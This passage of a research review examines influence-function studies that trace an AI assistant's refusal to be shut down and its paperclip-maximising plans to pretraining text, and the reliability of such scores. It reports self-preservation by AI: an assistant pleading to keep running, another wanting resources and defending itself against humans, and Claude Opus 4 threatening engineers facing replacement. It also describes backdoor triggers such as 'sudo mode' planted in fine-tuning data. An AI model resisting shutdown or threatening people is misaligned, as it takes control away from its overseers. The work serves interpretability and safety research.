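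Grosse and colleagues presumably meant something else, such as worked plans from which a model could learn to plan. The distinction is reasonable, because a story about a schemer can teach a model what schemers are like without teaching it to scheme. But we can't tell from the passages which lesson the model learned. The same page could teach it to imitate a character who plans and, to some small degree, to plan.

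The larger problem is that nobody has checked which passages this method ranks highest for a planned answer. The researchers could test copying with famous quotations, but they had no answer that they knew to be the result of planning.

The closest substitute is their work on mathematics. For a word problem about selling clips, the top passage on the 52-billion-parameter model was a transcript of someone solving a trigonometry problem, followed by a worked explanation of why your friends have more friends than you do. The step-by-step answer was thus traced to training text that also reasoned step by step. If planning worked the same way, the paperclips query should have turned up business plans or strategy guides. None of the five printed passages is one, which counts in favour of imitation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because worked mathematics is a recognisable genre, while people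 make plans in nearly every kind of text.

Finding no planning passages near the top is stronger evidence for imitation the more often planning would put them there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of the time imitation would leave such passages near the top, and that planning would do so 20 percent of the time. Finding none then multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which would move someone from 50 percent confidence to 54 percent. If planning left them there 90 percent of the time, finding none would multiply the odds by 9.5. No one has measured the true figure.

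A remark in Grosse's talk is better evidence against planning. He said that if you ask the assistant the same question about staplers, you don't get this sort of response. An agent that worked out what a superintelligent manufacturer would need should want to protect a stapler factory for the same reasons. An imitator would behave differently, because a large literature connects paperclips with ruthless machines and none connects them with staplers. Grosse gave no counts, and he was describing the finished assistant, not the smaller model behind the lists. Even so, changing one word in a prompt takes little effort, and here it separates the two explanations more clearly than the list of passages does.

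In a related query, Grosse and colleagues told the assistant that they had increased its number of parameters tenfold and asked for a good plan for producing paperclips, this time without mentioning a superintelligent agent. The assistant proposed turning all available matter on Earth into paperclips and then expanding into space. This fits the idea that the word "paperclips" alone evokes the thought experiment, although the mention of extra parameters may also have helped. The researchers did not publish the passages behind this answer.

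The refusal to be shut down shows little sign of planning. The assistant said that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue, not that it had to stay on to achieve something. It offered no bargain, made no threat, and conceded that its existence depended on the experiment. Someone arguing for planning would have to suppose that the assistant was hiding its real reasons. This method traces only the wording of the answer, which would then be a poor guide to those reasons.

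One could also run the stapler test on this answer by asking a character with no history in science fiction, such as a spreadsheet macro or a parking meter, for the same consent. If that character also pleaded to go on learning, stories about AI would look less important, and general habits of speech about living things would look more important.

### What outside readers made of the passages

Readers are apt to find connections in any list like this, so Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to get a view from outside the team. The workers read seven queries and the six most influential passages for each query on several model sizes. They summarised each passage and described in a sentence how it related to the query. Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found most of the passages relevant.

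The seven queries the workers looked at were two general-knowledge questions, about inflation and the first US president, a question about *The Lord of the Rings*, a physics problem, an arithmetic problem, a piece of code, and a query called trade. They did not include the shutdown, paperclips or superintelligent exchanges. No one outside the project rated the passages that made the study famous, so the sorting of the ten passages above has no independent check.

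Of the three, Trade is the most closely related. A person tells the assistant that it contains separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and suggests that the two could make deals. The assistant calls this a terrible idea. For the 52-billion-parameter model, three of the top six passages were about AI: one on training a cleaning robot safely, one on misconceptions about the movement for beneficial AI, and one presenting an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. The other three were an internet troll's account of the job, a proposal for emissions trading, and a story about a slug that believes it is a snail.

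The proportion is close to that in the shutdown list, where four of ten passages feature a talking machine. A good part of each list is clearly on theme, and the rest ranges from loosely related to baffling.

The design of the study probably made the passages look more relevant than they are. The instructions told workers that the passages may have influenced the chatbot, and that the questions were meant to find out why and how. Workers could answer that a passage was irrelevant, and sometimes did, but they were looking for a connection. One worker linked an article about *Doctor Who* to George Washington because both texts mention a "first" of something. Another linked a passage on photography to a question about a bullet through the word "shot". A third thought the harmful behaviour of some shadows in the slug story might correspond to the assistant's talk of harmfulness.

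The workers also saw no randomly chosen passages, so we can't tell how often people would find a connection where there is none. A better design would mix top-ranked passages with random ones, hide which is which, and ask readers to guess. If readers could not tell the two groups apart for the shutdown answer, we would have to attribute much of the apparent theme to their imagination. Since the top ten passages include four talking machines, we expect readers could tell the groups apart, but probably not for every passage.

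The workers did note one case of matching text that bears on copying. The physics question put to the assistant asks where a bullet goes if someone shoots it straight into the sky, ignoring gravity and air resistance. One training passage that ranked high for the 810-million-parameter model contained two sentences of that prompt word for word, in what seems to be a conversation with Stephen Hawking. Grosse and colleagues report no such match for the answers about shutdown and power.

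### Later claims about where the behaviour comes from

We found no later study that traces an answer about shutdown to its pretraining text, in either an open or a private corpus. The evidence on specific passages therefore still comes from one company's models, three exchanges and one sample of a private corpus. Anyone repeating the work on a model with public training data could do three things that readers of the 2023 study can't: count how often talking machines appear in the corpus, search all of it for copied sentences, and publish the top few hundred passages for others to sort.

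Anthropic has since made a broader claim about newer models. In tests before its 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) reports that the company now believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes a technical post in which Anthropic researchers write that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour through science fiction stories.

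The 2023 passages only partly support this. Self-interested machines are prominent in the passages for the two answers about power, but those passages come mostly from essays by people who worry about AI. The shutdown passages include more fiction, but HAL is courteous in them and the household AI, though sinister, is not trying to survive. Blackmail in a staged test is also a different behaviour from a polite refusal, and a model trained years later may have learned to blackmail from different text.

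Anthropic bases part of its case on the kinds of training that improved the model's behavior. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that alignment improved after training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. This is good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that stories caused the original problem, since new training can override a habit whatever its source. Experiments that change what models read about AI during pretraining, such as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), test the causal claim more directly.

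## Comparing what small and large models draw on

Grosse and colleagues ran their queries on models of four sizes and found that the kind of training passage that influenced the answers changed with model size. Anthropic calls this perhaps the most striking trend in the study. For the answer refusing to be shut down, the influential passages were about talking machines and people close to death at 52 billion parameters, but about church history and coalition politics at 810 million. Analysing a small model takes far less computation than analysing a large one, so it matters whether the passages found for a small model can substitute for those found for a large one.

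### The small model's lists

These are the ten most influential passages for the refusal on the 810-million-parameter model.

| Place | Passage | Wording that overlaps with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Anglican church in America after the Revolution | "existing under their own authority" |
| 2 | A crisis in Israel's governing coalition | "continue existing" |
| 3 | Why investors trust economic analysis | "continue existing" |
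| 4 | How automation will change jobs | "continue existing" |
| 5 | Spam comments about cannabis oil | "as long as", "I understand" |
| 6 | A woman's career in the technology industry | "existing in spaces and worlds" |
| 7 | A spirit explains what souls are for | "existing on all its civilisations" |
| 8 | Arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh | "existing quietly underground" |
| 9 | The expansion of NATO | "mandate for existing" |
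| 10 | The US Senate and its budget rules | "insisted on existing" |

Nine of the ten passages contain the word "existing", which appears once in the assistant's answer. In all nine it is a verb, although much web text uses it as an adjective, as in "existing customers". The small model's match is therefore slightly more specific than shared spelling, but it is still a match of wording. The passage closest in theme is the seventh, where the spirit says that souls wish to remain on Earth, and it ranks below the spam.

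Grosse and colleagues report that the top 20 passages for this model all share short phrases with the query but are at most vaguely related to its meaning. Most of the influence comes from the overlapping words.

The top passage in the paperclips list is mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, followed by a student's repeated apology for having no paper to upload. It scored 0.910, so one more copy would make the plan about 2.5 times as probable. The other four passages are instructions for setting up server-monitoring software, a description of a search engine, a student's list of songs he has written, and a forum thread by someone choosing between two men. The assistant's plan is a bulleted list, and these passages mainly share its hyphens and the phrase "such as". The small model appears to be learning the layout of the answer.

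When asked "What are your goals?", the assistant said that it wanted resources to survive and would defend itself against humans and "other hostile agents". The small model's top passage for this answer is a jumble of text about servers for the computer game Minecraft. It includes the sentence "The aim is to gather resources, survive and defend yourself" and later mentions "hostile players". Grosse and colleagues rightly treat this as overlapping wording, but the sentence also describes an agent with nearly the same goals, so we can't tell from this passage whether the small model matched the words or the situation.

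An untuned model of 810 million parameters would probably very rarely refuse to be shut down. The comparison is about which training texts would make one fixed refusal more likely under each model, not why a small model would object to being shut down if it ever did.

### The trade query at three sizes

For the shutdown query, the study prints lists only for the smallest and largest models. The crowdworkers' summaries also cover the 6.4-billion-parameter model, and include the trade query about deals between the assistant's modules. There the assistant warns that such deals encourage "a race to the bottom".

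For the smallest model, that phrase accounts for much of the list. One passage complains that popular entertainment is in a race to the bottom, and another reports a warning by Microsoft's president about facial recognition and artificial intelligence. The rest are about the Book of Revelation, Barack Obama, Spanish politics, and film listings that include *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list looks no better. Its top passage is about commercial uses of AI, and the other five are about herpes viruses, self-help, a baby monitor, a doctor's work with drug companies, and the ketogenic diet. Three of the largest model's six passages are about AI, compared with one for the smallest model, or two if we count the film listings. If these lists are typical, relevance appears somewhere between 6.4 and 52 billion parameters rather than rising steadily with size.

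One of the simple factual queries shows the opposite pattern. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the workers' notes mention Washington for four of the smallest model's top six passages, none of the middle model's and two of the largest model's. The largest model's top passage is an article about *Doctor Who*. The workers' lists include passages that the sparsity filter would have removed, so they look worse than the lists in the main text. Even so, a reader who saw only these three lists might conclude that the smallest model understood the query best.

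The trend is clearer in longer answers. For the false claims about Justin Bieber, the small model's top 50 passages all contain keywords such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news and parodies. For the word problem about selling clips, the passage shown for the small model comes from a lawsuit over clips that failed to hold up a lift. The researchers skipped five higher-ranked passages that mostly repeat meaningless tokens.

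These judgments come from reading, and nobody compared the sizes blind. Counting the words shared between answer and passage at each size would have been easy and would show how much the overlap falls.

### Scores that fall as models grow

The workers' summaries also give influence scores. The table shows the highest score for each of their seven queries.

| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
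|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet fired into the sky | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Who took the Ring to Mount Doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |
| How inflation is measured | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| First US president | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Babysitter's earnings | 9.924 | 0.456 | 0.375 |
| Binary search code | 0.277 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Trade between modules | 0.790 | 0.637 | 0.126 |

The largest model always has the lowest score, although the middle model scores higher than the smallest for three queries. The score of 9.924 belongs to a passage about a German politician that has no visible link to babysitting. Taken literally, this score means that one more copy of the passage would make the worked solution about 20,000 times as probable. That is hard to believe, and the linear estimate is more likely wrong here. Some of the odd passages found for small models may therefore be errors of the method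 rather than evidence about how small models learn.

The large model's lower scores don't by themselves make its ranking less trustworthy, because the gaps between passages shrink roughly in proportion. On the trade query, the first passage scores about 1.6 times as high as the sixth on the smallest model and 1.5 times as high on the largest. But each passage accounts for less of the large model's answer, so a list of ten probably covers a smaller part of what produced it.

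Both changes may have the same explanation. As described earlier, a token that the model already predicts with confidence adds very little to a score. A small model predicts wording like "continue existing" poorly, so any text that uses it helps. A large model may predict that wording easily once it is clear that the speaker objects, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the speaker objects at all. Passages about speakers who want to go on living would reduce that uncertainty. One could test our guess by splitting the score over the words of the answer and checking whether the sentence of refusal takes a larger share as models grow.

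If this explanation is right, the small model's list reflects its trouble with phrasing more than where it would get the idea of refusing. Contrasting refusal with consent, with the phrasing matched as closely as possible, might then give more similar lists for models of different sizes.

### The same refusal in Korean and Turkish

Grosse and colleagues also tested abstraction without relying on a reader's judgment. For each model, they took the ten English passages that ranked highest for the refusal, translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, and measured how much those passages influenced the translations. A passage that matters only because it contains the word "existing" should have no effect on the translations.

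The English passages had almost no influence on the translated refusals in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. This is the study's best evidence for the trend, because it covers all four models and the measure excludes shared English words. It also confirms that the passages on the small model's list were there because of their wording.

This result does not isolate the theme of survival, though, because the same test on "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" showed the same growth. Larger models have learned more Korean and Turkish, and they may store what they learn in a form that several languages share. If so, passages that plainly state a chemical fact would also carry over between languages, without being more abstract in the sense that matters for HAL. The ten passages also differ from model to model, so the result reflects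 changes in both the passages and the model.

The published results are shaded cells rather than numbers, so we can't say what fraction of the influence survived translation. The two translations also aren't quite equivalent, because the Turkish version, unlike the English original, repeats the sentence about enjoying living and learning at the end. An easier test would keep everything in English and reword the refusal without its distinctive phrases, for example "I'd rather you left me running". This would remove the shared wording without also testing the model's Korean.

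### Where in the network the influence falls

Grosse and colleagues also compared where in the network influence falls for different kinds of answer. In the largest model, influence was spread almost evenly through the network when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 passages for each, but individual queries differed a good deal. For memorised quotations and simple facts, influence fell mostly in the upper layers, near the output. For mathematics, code and translation, it fell in the middle layers, and so did most of the influence for role-play.

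The inflation query shows the same split between theme and wording as the question about goals. When the researchers ranked passages for it by the middle layers alone, the top one discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income but didn't mention the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer. The top passages for the upper and lower layers both mentioned it.

If small models match on wording, we might expect their influence to be further from the middle layers. The evidence is mixed. On the 810-million-parameter model, influence for facts and quotations was again in the upper layers, while influence for role-play and translation again leaned towards the middle, except for the role-play queries about goals and trade. Mathematics and code showed no clear pattern, which the researchers suggest reflects the small model's poor grasp of those subjects.

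The influence on a role-play answer can therefore fall in the middle layers even when the top passages share little more than phrases with it, so the layer pattern alone is weak evidence that a model has drawn on a theme. The pattern is still a practical reason to compute influence across the whole network. Many earlier studies computed it only on the final layer to save computation, and they would have missed most of the middle layers' contribution to a role-play answer.

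### When the answer comes before the prompt

The passages that influence the large model can differ from the query in wording, but they tend to present the information in the same order. For the query about the first president, Grosse and colleagues noticed that influential passages consistently named the office before the man. They tested this with an invented fact that the model could not already know, using the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the answer "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote possible training sentences and computed how much each would influence the answer.

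| Training sentence | Influence on "Zorald Pfaff" |
|---|---|
| Names the office, then Zorald Pfaff, in various wordings | High |
| Names the office but leaves out Zorald Pfaff | Near zero |
| "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | Much lower |
| Starts with Zorald Pfaff but leaves out the office | About the same as the reversed sentence |

Deleting the office from the reversed sentence changes nothing, so any remaining influence must come from the name itself. The model becomes slightly more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff" in any context, but it has not learned that he was president. A test with an invented substance, "gleem", gave the same result.

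The effect also appears in translation. For an English sentence followed by its Mandarin translation, the most influential training passages mostly have the English first too. The researchers report that putting the Mandarin first cut a passage's influence by a factor of ten or more, though in their printed example it fell about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text without the English scored 0.020. The trend reportedly held across model sizes from 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

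The likely cause is that a network processes the words it has already seen starting in its lower layers, and works out the next word in its upper layers. When a training sentence begins with "George Washington", the model has already read the name, so the update changes the lower layers. To answer the question, the model has to produce the name, which depends on the upper layers. The two sets of layers have separate weights, so learning in one set does not directly carry over to the other.

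Consider what this would mean for fiction. Here are two invented versions of the same scene:

- The engineer told the computer that she had to switch it off. "I would rather go on," it replied.
- "I would rather go on," the computer told the engineer who had come to switch it off.

In the first, the shutdown comes before the plea, as in the assistant's exchange, so the model learns to predict the plea with the shutdown in context. In the second, the model has to predict the plea before the text mentions the shutdown or reveals that a computer is speaking. If stories behave like the Astrobia sentences, the second version teaches the model that a plea may come before a shutdown, but not that a shutdown should prompt a plea, so it would influence the refusal no more than the plea alone.

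A count of the stories about reluctant machines in a corpus would include both versions. English dialogue often names the speaker after the speech, so the difference could affect many sentences, although in a long scene the earlier text usually makes clear who is speaking and what is at stake. Word order also varies in essays. For example, "If you try to switch it off, it will resist" follows the order of the query, but "it will resist being switched off" reverses it.

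Still, we don't know whether order matters this much for role-play. In the HAL scene, HAL says it is sorry after Chandra tells it that the crew has to leave, which is the right order. But HAL's remark about enjoying working with human beings opens the passage, before any bad news, and the man dying in the desert receives no request. If these passages work by teaching the model how someone who wants to keep existing sounds, they don't need to link a request to a refusal, and order would matter less than it does for a president's name.

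Researchers could settle this with little effort by writing three versions of the same shutdown scene, one with the refusal after the request, one with it before the request and one with no refusal, and comparing their scores. Grosse and colleagues recommend such experiments to find out which feature of a passage matters, but they published only the ones on facts and translation.

They also point out that full training could connect the two orders in ways that influence functions can't detect. If so, stories in the "wrong" order contributed to the refusal, but the scan ranked them too low.

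### Facts and reasoning in later studies

Two later studies used other companies' models and more queries. Neither covered self-preservation, but both bear on whether influential text becomes more relevant as models grow.

Chang and colleagues, whose TrackStar method is described above, trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They traced facts, so a program could check whether a passage stated the fact. For the largest model, they also searched the entire training corpus of 365 million passages instead of a sample. They scored each method by the rank of the first passage that stated the fact, giving 1 for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on.

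TrackStar's average was 0.34 and BM25's was 0.69. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 85 percent of the facts, compared with 52 percent for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages again had more effect on the model, raising the probability of the correct answer more than 2.5 times as much as BM25's did. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, even the sentences known to state the fact had a little over half the effect of the text TrackStar retrieved.

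As the models grew and trained on more text, the passages that influenced them were more likely to state the fact. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, even at 8 billion parameters.

In larger models, the passages that influenced factual answers moved closer to what a word search finds, while those that influenced the shutdown refusal moved further from it. These results are consistent because both shifts are towards the meaning of the answer. A fact about Zorald Pfaff depends on his name, so the most relevant text contains it. A wish to go on living can be expressed in almost any words, so a model that has learned the concept can draw on text with none of the answer's phrases.

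The study also gives reasons to read the small model's lists with care, because shared words can be informative. Asked where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A first name can suggest where a person comes from, so the model may have been making an educated guess. It is hard to see how text about arsenic could similarly inform an answer about not wanting to be shut down.

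Chang and colleagues also found that long or repetitive passages sometimes ranked high with little connection to the question. When their model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one top passage repeated a website notice containing the word "English" over and over. They suspect this happens because a passage's gradient adds up over its tokens, so many weak matches can outweigh one good one. The page of "paper" may rank first for the same reason, in which case its rank is better evidence of how influence scores work than of how small models think of paperclips.

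In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied how documents in 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text influenced models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, but a document that influenced the response to one mathematical problem tended to have a similar influence on others of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents for mathematics showed how to reach a solution, with formulas or code. The researchers conclude that the models reason by combining procedures learned from many examples, not by looking up answers.

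The study also used EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the method found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Either the models got many of the facts from less obvious text, or the method missed the documents that mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with a controlled evaluation, described in the next section.

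Comparing questions would also be useful in work on shutdown. A researcher could write twenty differently worded shutdown requests, collect the refusals, and check whether the same passages influence all of them. If they do, the model has probably learned something general about how a threatened machine responds, as it learned a general method for arithmetic. If different passages influence each refusal, they may reflect the wording of each exchange. The 2023 study can't distinguish these cases because it analysed only one refusal.

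### Size and the other differences between models

Developers usually train larger models on more text, and Chang and colleagues found that the passages became more relevant with both parameters and training. Grosse and colleagues do not separate the effects of size and training. They also used a coarser version of EK-FAC on the largest model, which makes the comparison less clean, though it probably couldn't account for the change from a list about parliaments to a list about talking machines.

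There is evidence that the stage of training matters apart from model size. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights, without tracing any particular answer. They used public models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Literature mattered more early in training and science and technology mattered more later, and this pattern was broadly the same at every size. These results are not direct evidence about refusals. But if fiction has much of its influence early, scores computed on the finished model could understate that influence at any size.

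Other researchers don't agree on what the 2023 study found. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise it as showing that surface features rather than meaning drive influence. That fairly describes the small model's lists and the word-order experiments, but it is nearly the opposite of what Grosse and colleagues concluded about their largest model. Anyone who cites the study for either view should name the model size.

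We think the trend from wording to meaning is probably real for longer answers, mainly because of the translation test. But the evidence comes from four models trained by one company, and the largest was far smaller than the leading models of 2023. The models that people now ask about shutdown are larger still. If influence keeps getting more abstract as models grow, the top passages for a current model could be so general that a reader would see no link to shutdown and would dismiss them as noise, as readily as the small model's page on the Anglican church.

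## Checking whether the influence scores are reliable

An influence score can be unreliable in three ways. The program may calculate it inaccurately. An accurately calculated score may still poorly predict what would happen if developers retrained the model without the passage. Even if the score does predict retraining, readers may misjudge why the passage matters, for example by crediting its talking computer when something else in the text had the effect. Researchers have studied all three problems, but mostly on smaller models and on answers other than refusals to be shut down.

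### Accuracy of the calculation

The main evidence that the scores match their mathematical target is the comparison between EK-FAC and the PBRF described earlier, which only covers models of up to 810 million parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues have since checked another shortcut from the 2023 study. Grosse and colleagues had compressed each prepared query gradient to rank 32 so that they could trace many queries in one scan, and found that this hardly changed the scores. Sindlinger's team ranked the same 500,000 candidate sentences with this scheme and with two others that compress the gradients of the training text instead. They used 16 pairs of test sentences for each of four points of grammar.

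The two other schemes produced very similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Query batching's rankings matched theirs much less, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75. Even so, the share of relevant sentences in its top ten was never more than 6 percentage points below the best scheme's.

All three schemes are approximations, so the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. It also covers only 16 pairs, which is a small sample. But it suggests that the ranking of individual passages depends on engineering choices that have nothing to do with the model. With a different scheme, the HAL scene might not have ranked first for the shutdown answer. The mix of passages near the top is probably more stable.

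### Predicting the effect of retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how well influence scores predict the effect of removing a training example, using image classifiers of increasing size. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest scores and measured the effect of removing each one. To do this, they continued training from the trained weights for 6 percent of the original number of steps instead of retraining from scratch.

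On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the influence scores and the measured effects was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for each of the two test images checked.

Part of the problem was that the scores were checked against the effect of removing a single image, which is hard to measure. When Basu's team trained the ImageNet model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of one missing image, so they suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

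In the 2,600-parameter network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so a method that does well on average can still do badly on a particular query, such as the one that produced the shutdown answer. The scores in that network were accurate for the most influential images and much less accurate for images further down the ranking. If language models behaved the same way, the top of the list would be the most reliable part, but the model behind the HAL result has 20 million times as many parameters, so the pattern may not hold there.

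Bae and colleagues later explained most of the mismatch by showing that the formula estimates the PBRF, not the result of retraining. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures that earlier researchers had used to validate the method.

### Retraining is noisy

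Retraining on the same corpus gives a different model each time, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines the influence of a passage as the change in that distribution when the passage is missing from the corpus. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method might predict the change in the distribution well and still fail to predict the outcome of any one retraining run.

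Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing a single passage. Suppose, for example, that the log-probability of the refusal varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing one passage lowers its average by 0.1. For that drop to be twice its standard error, a researcher would have to train 800 models with the passage and 800 without it. If removing a whole class of text lowered the average by 2, two models with that text and two without it would be enough.

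Mlodozeniec's team also give influence functions a better justification than the textbook derivation, which assumes a single best set of weights. They prove that differentiating through every training step gives results that converge to those of the influence formula as training goes on, except in directions where the loss is flat. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two calculations had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. But the proof assumes that training continues with ever smaller steps until the weights settle into a local minimum, and developers stop training language models well before that.

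The HAL scene's score is therefore best read as a guess that, on average over many models trained on the same corpus, an extra copy of the scene would make the refusal slightly more likely. We can't use it to predict what any particular retrained model would answer.

In one of Mlodozeniec's small regression tasks, removing a certain training point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions of retrained models much more spread out. Some stories about machines could likewise affect how consistently models refuse shutdown without changing how often they refuse on average, and a ranking by influence score would miss those stories.

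### Groups of passages

Deleting one of many similar stories may change almost nothing, even if together they are the whole cause of an answer. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculated exactly how large the gap between individual and joint effects can be in linear regression.

Suppose the training data contains c identical copies of an example. Then:

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one copy) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

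Here h is the leverage of one copy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own label. If there are ten copies, each with a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one. Adding up the ten influence scores would predict only about 9 times the effect, because the influence formula ignores leverage. When only one copy is removed, the other nine keep the prediction nearly the same. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and expect it for clusters of similar examples as well as exact copies.

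Effects can also cancel, so that removing either of two examples raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing just one of them. To handle such interactions, Hu's team tested a procedure that removes the most influential example, recomputes all the scores and repeats. It did better than a single ranking, including on classification tasks and nonlinear networks, but using it on a corpus of millions of passages would require a new scan after each removal.

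*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained on the 500 to 5,000 images with the highest individual scores were worse than classifiers trained on random images, because the chosen sets left out entire classes. The images were good choices individually but too alike to work as a set. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Patel and colleagues, together with Hu's, as evidence that leave-one-out effects tend not to capture the effects of groups of examples.

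Arguments about the shutdown answer that add up scores are weaker because the effects of passages may not add. The earlier estimate that about seven passages scoring 0.1 would double the answer's probability assumed that they do. It probably overstates the effect of adding copies to the data, since in linear regression each extra copy of an example has a smaller effect than the one before. For removing text, the sum of the scores can understate the effect. For example, HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors appears in a great many jokes and retellings, and deleting all of them could change a model far more than we would expect from the sum of their scores.

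So we can't tell from the low scores of individual passages whether AI-themed text as a whole had a large or small effect. The effect could be small if the stories about human survival in the list were enough to produce the refusal without the AI-themed text.

### Poor results on fine-tuned chat models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the harshest assessment of influence functions on language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on small datasets in which they knew which examples should matter. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

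In the first of three tasks, they mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24 percent to about 90 percent. Harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48 percent, so the harmful examples caused the increase. In the second task, the method had to find training examples from the same category as a test question, such as a particular emotion or kind of arithmetic. In the third, they planted secret phrases, such as "sudo mode", that made the model misbehave, and the method had to find the training examples containing the same phrase.

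They tested two influence estimators, LiSSA and DataInf, and the plain dot product of gradients. For comparison, they also looked for the training examples whose internal representations in the model were most similar to the test question's. The table gives the results for Llama 2. Accuracy is how often a method correctly identified the most influential example.

| Task | Three gradient methods | Similar representations |
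|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 14–39% | 100% |
| Same kind of arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% |
| Same secret phrase, one phrase in the data | 72–73% | 100% |
| Same secret phrase, five phrases in the data | 26–42.6% | 100% |

The similarity method does less well when the goal is to find all the harmful examples. When these made up 8 percent of the data, it found only about half of them in its top 20 for Llama 2 and 16 percent for Mistral. It still did better than the gradient methods, which found between 10 and 14 percent.

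Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure, one of which is approximation error. The curvature matrix of such a model has zero curvature in nearly all directions, so once we add damping, its inverse is close to the inverse of the damping alone. The calculation then reduces to the plain dot product, which would explain why the estimators often gave almost the same results with and without the curvature correction.

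The second reason is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradient methods' accuracy rose and fell as training went on. The third is that influence functions track changes in the weights, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests.

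The last argument is weaker than it looks. An influence score depends on how far the weights move in the directions that change the answer, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores. The approximation argument also requires the damping to be large compared with the curvature that matters. That doesn't seem to have been true in the 2023 study, where the correction clearly changed the rankings.

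There are other reasons why these results may not carry over to pretraining:

- Li's team did not test EK-FAC.
- Their datasets held between 40 and 1,000 examples, whereas a pretraining corpus has billions of passages, and LoRA changes only a tiny part of the network.
- In all three tasks, the right answer was an example that resembled the test question. A method that looks for resemblance has a built-in advantage there. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining text that raises the probability of a fact often doesn't state the fact.

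The HAL list may still be unreliable, because the gradient methods did well when harmful examples made up half of the data but failed when they made up 8 percent. Stories about reluctant computers surely make up much less than 8 percent of web text. But if EK-FAC had failed in the same way on the pretraining corpus, the top ten passages would be random and would almost certainly not include four with talking machines. The list is therefore evidence against a complete failure, though not against a partial one.

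### Text with a known property

None of these tests answers the question that most readers of an influence list care about, which is whether the text at the top has the property that produced the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on pretrained models by arranging to know the property in advance. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a rule of grammar, and filter out all the training text that shows it.
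2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without that text.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong, since the removed text should explain those.
4. Compute influence scores on the full model for these questions, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences come from the text that the other model never saw.

They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a grammatical rule, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For facts, they used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as the one between Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question. They limited the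 analysis to facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. Only 601 facts met this threshold in the main corpus, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 did.

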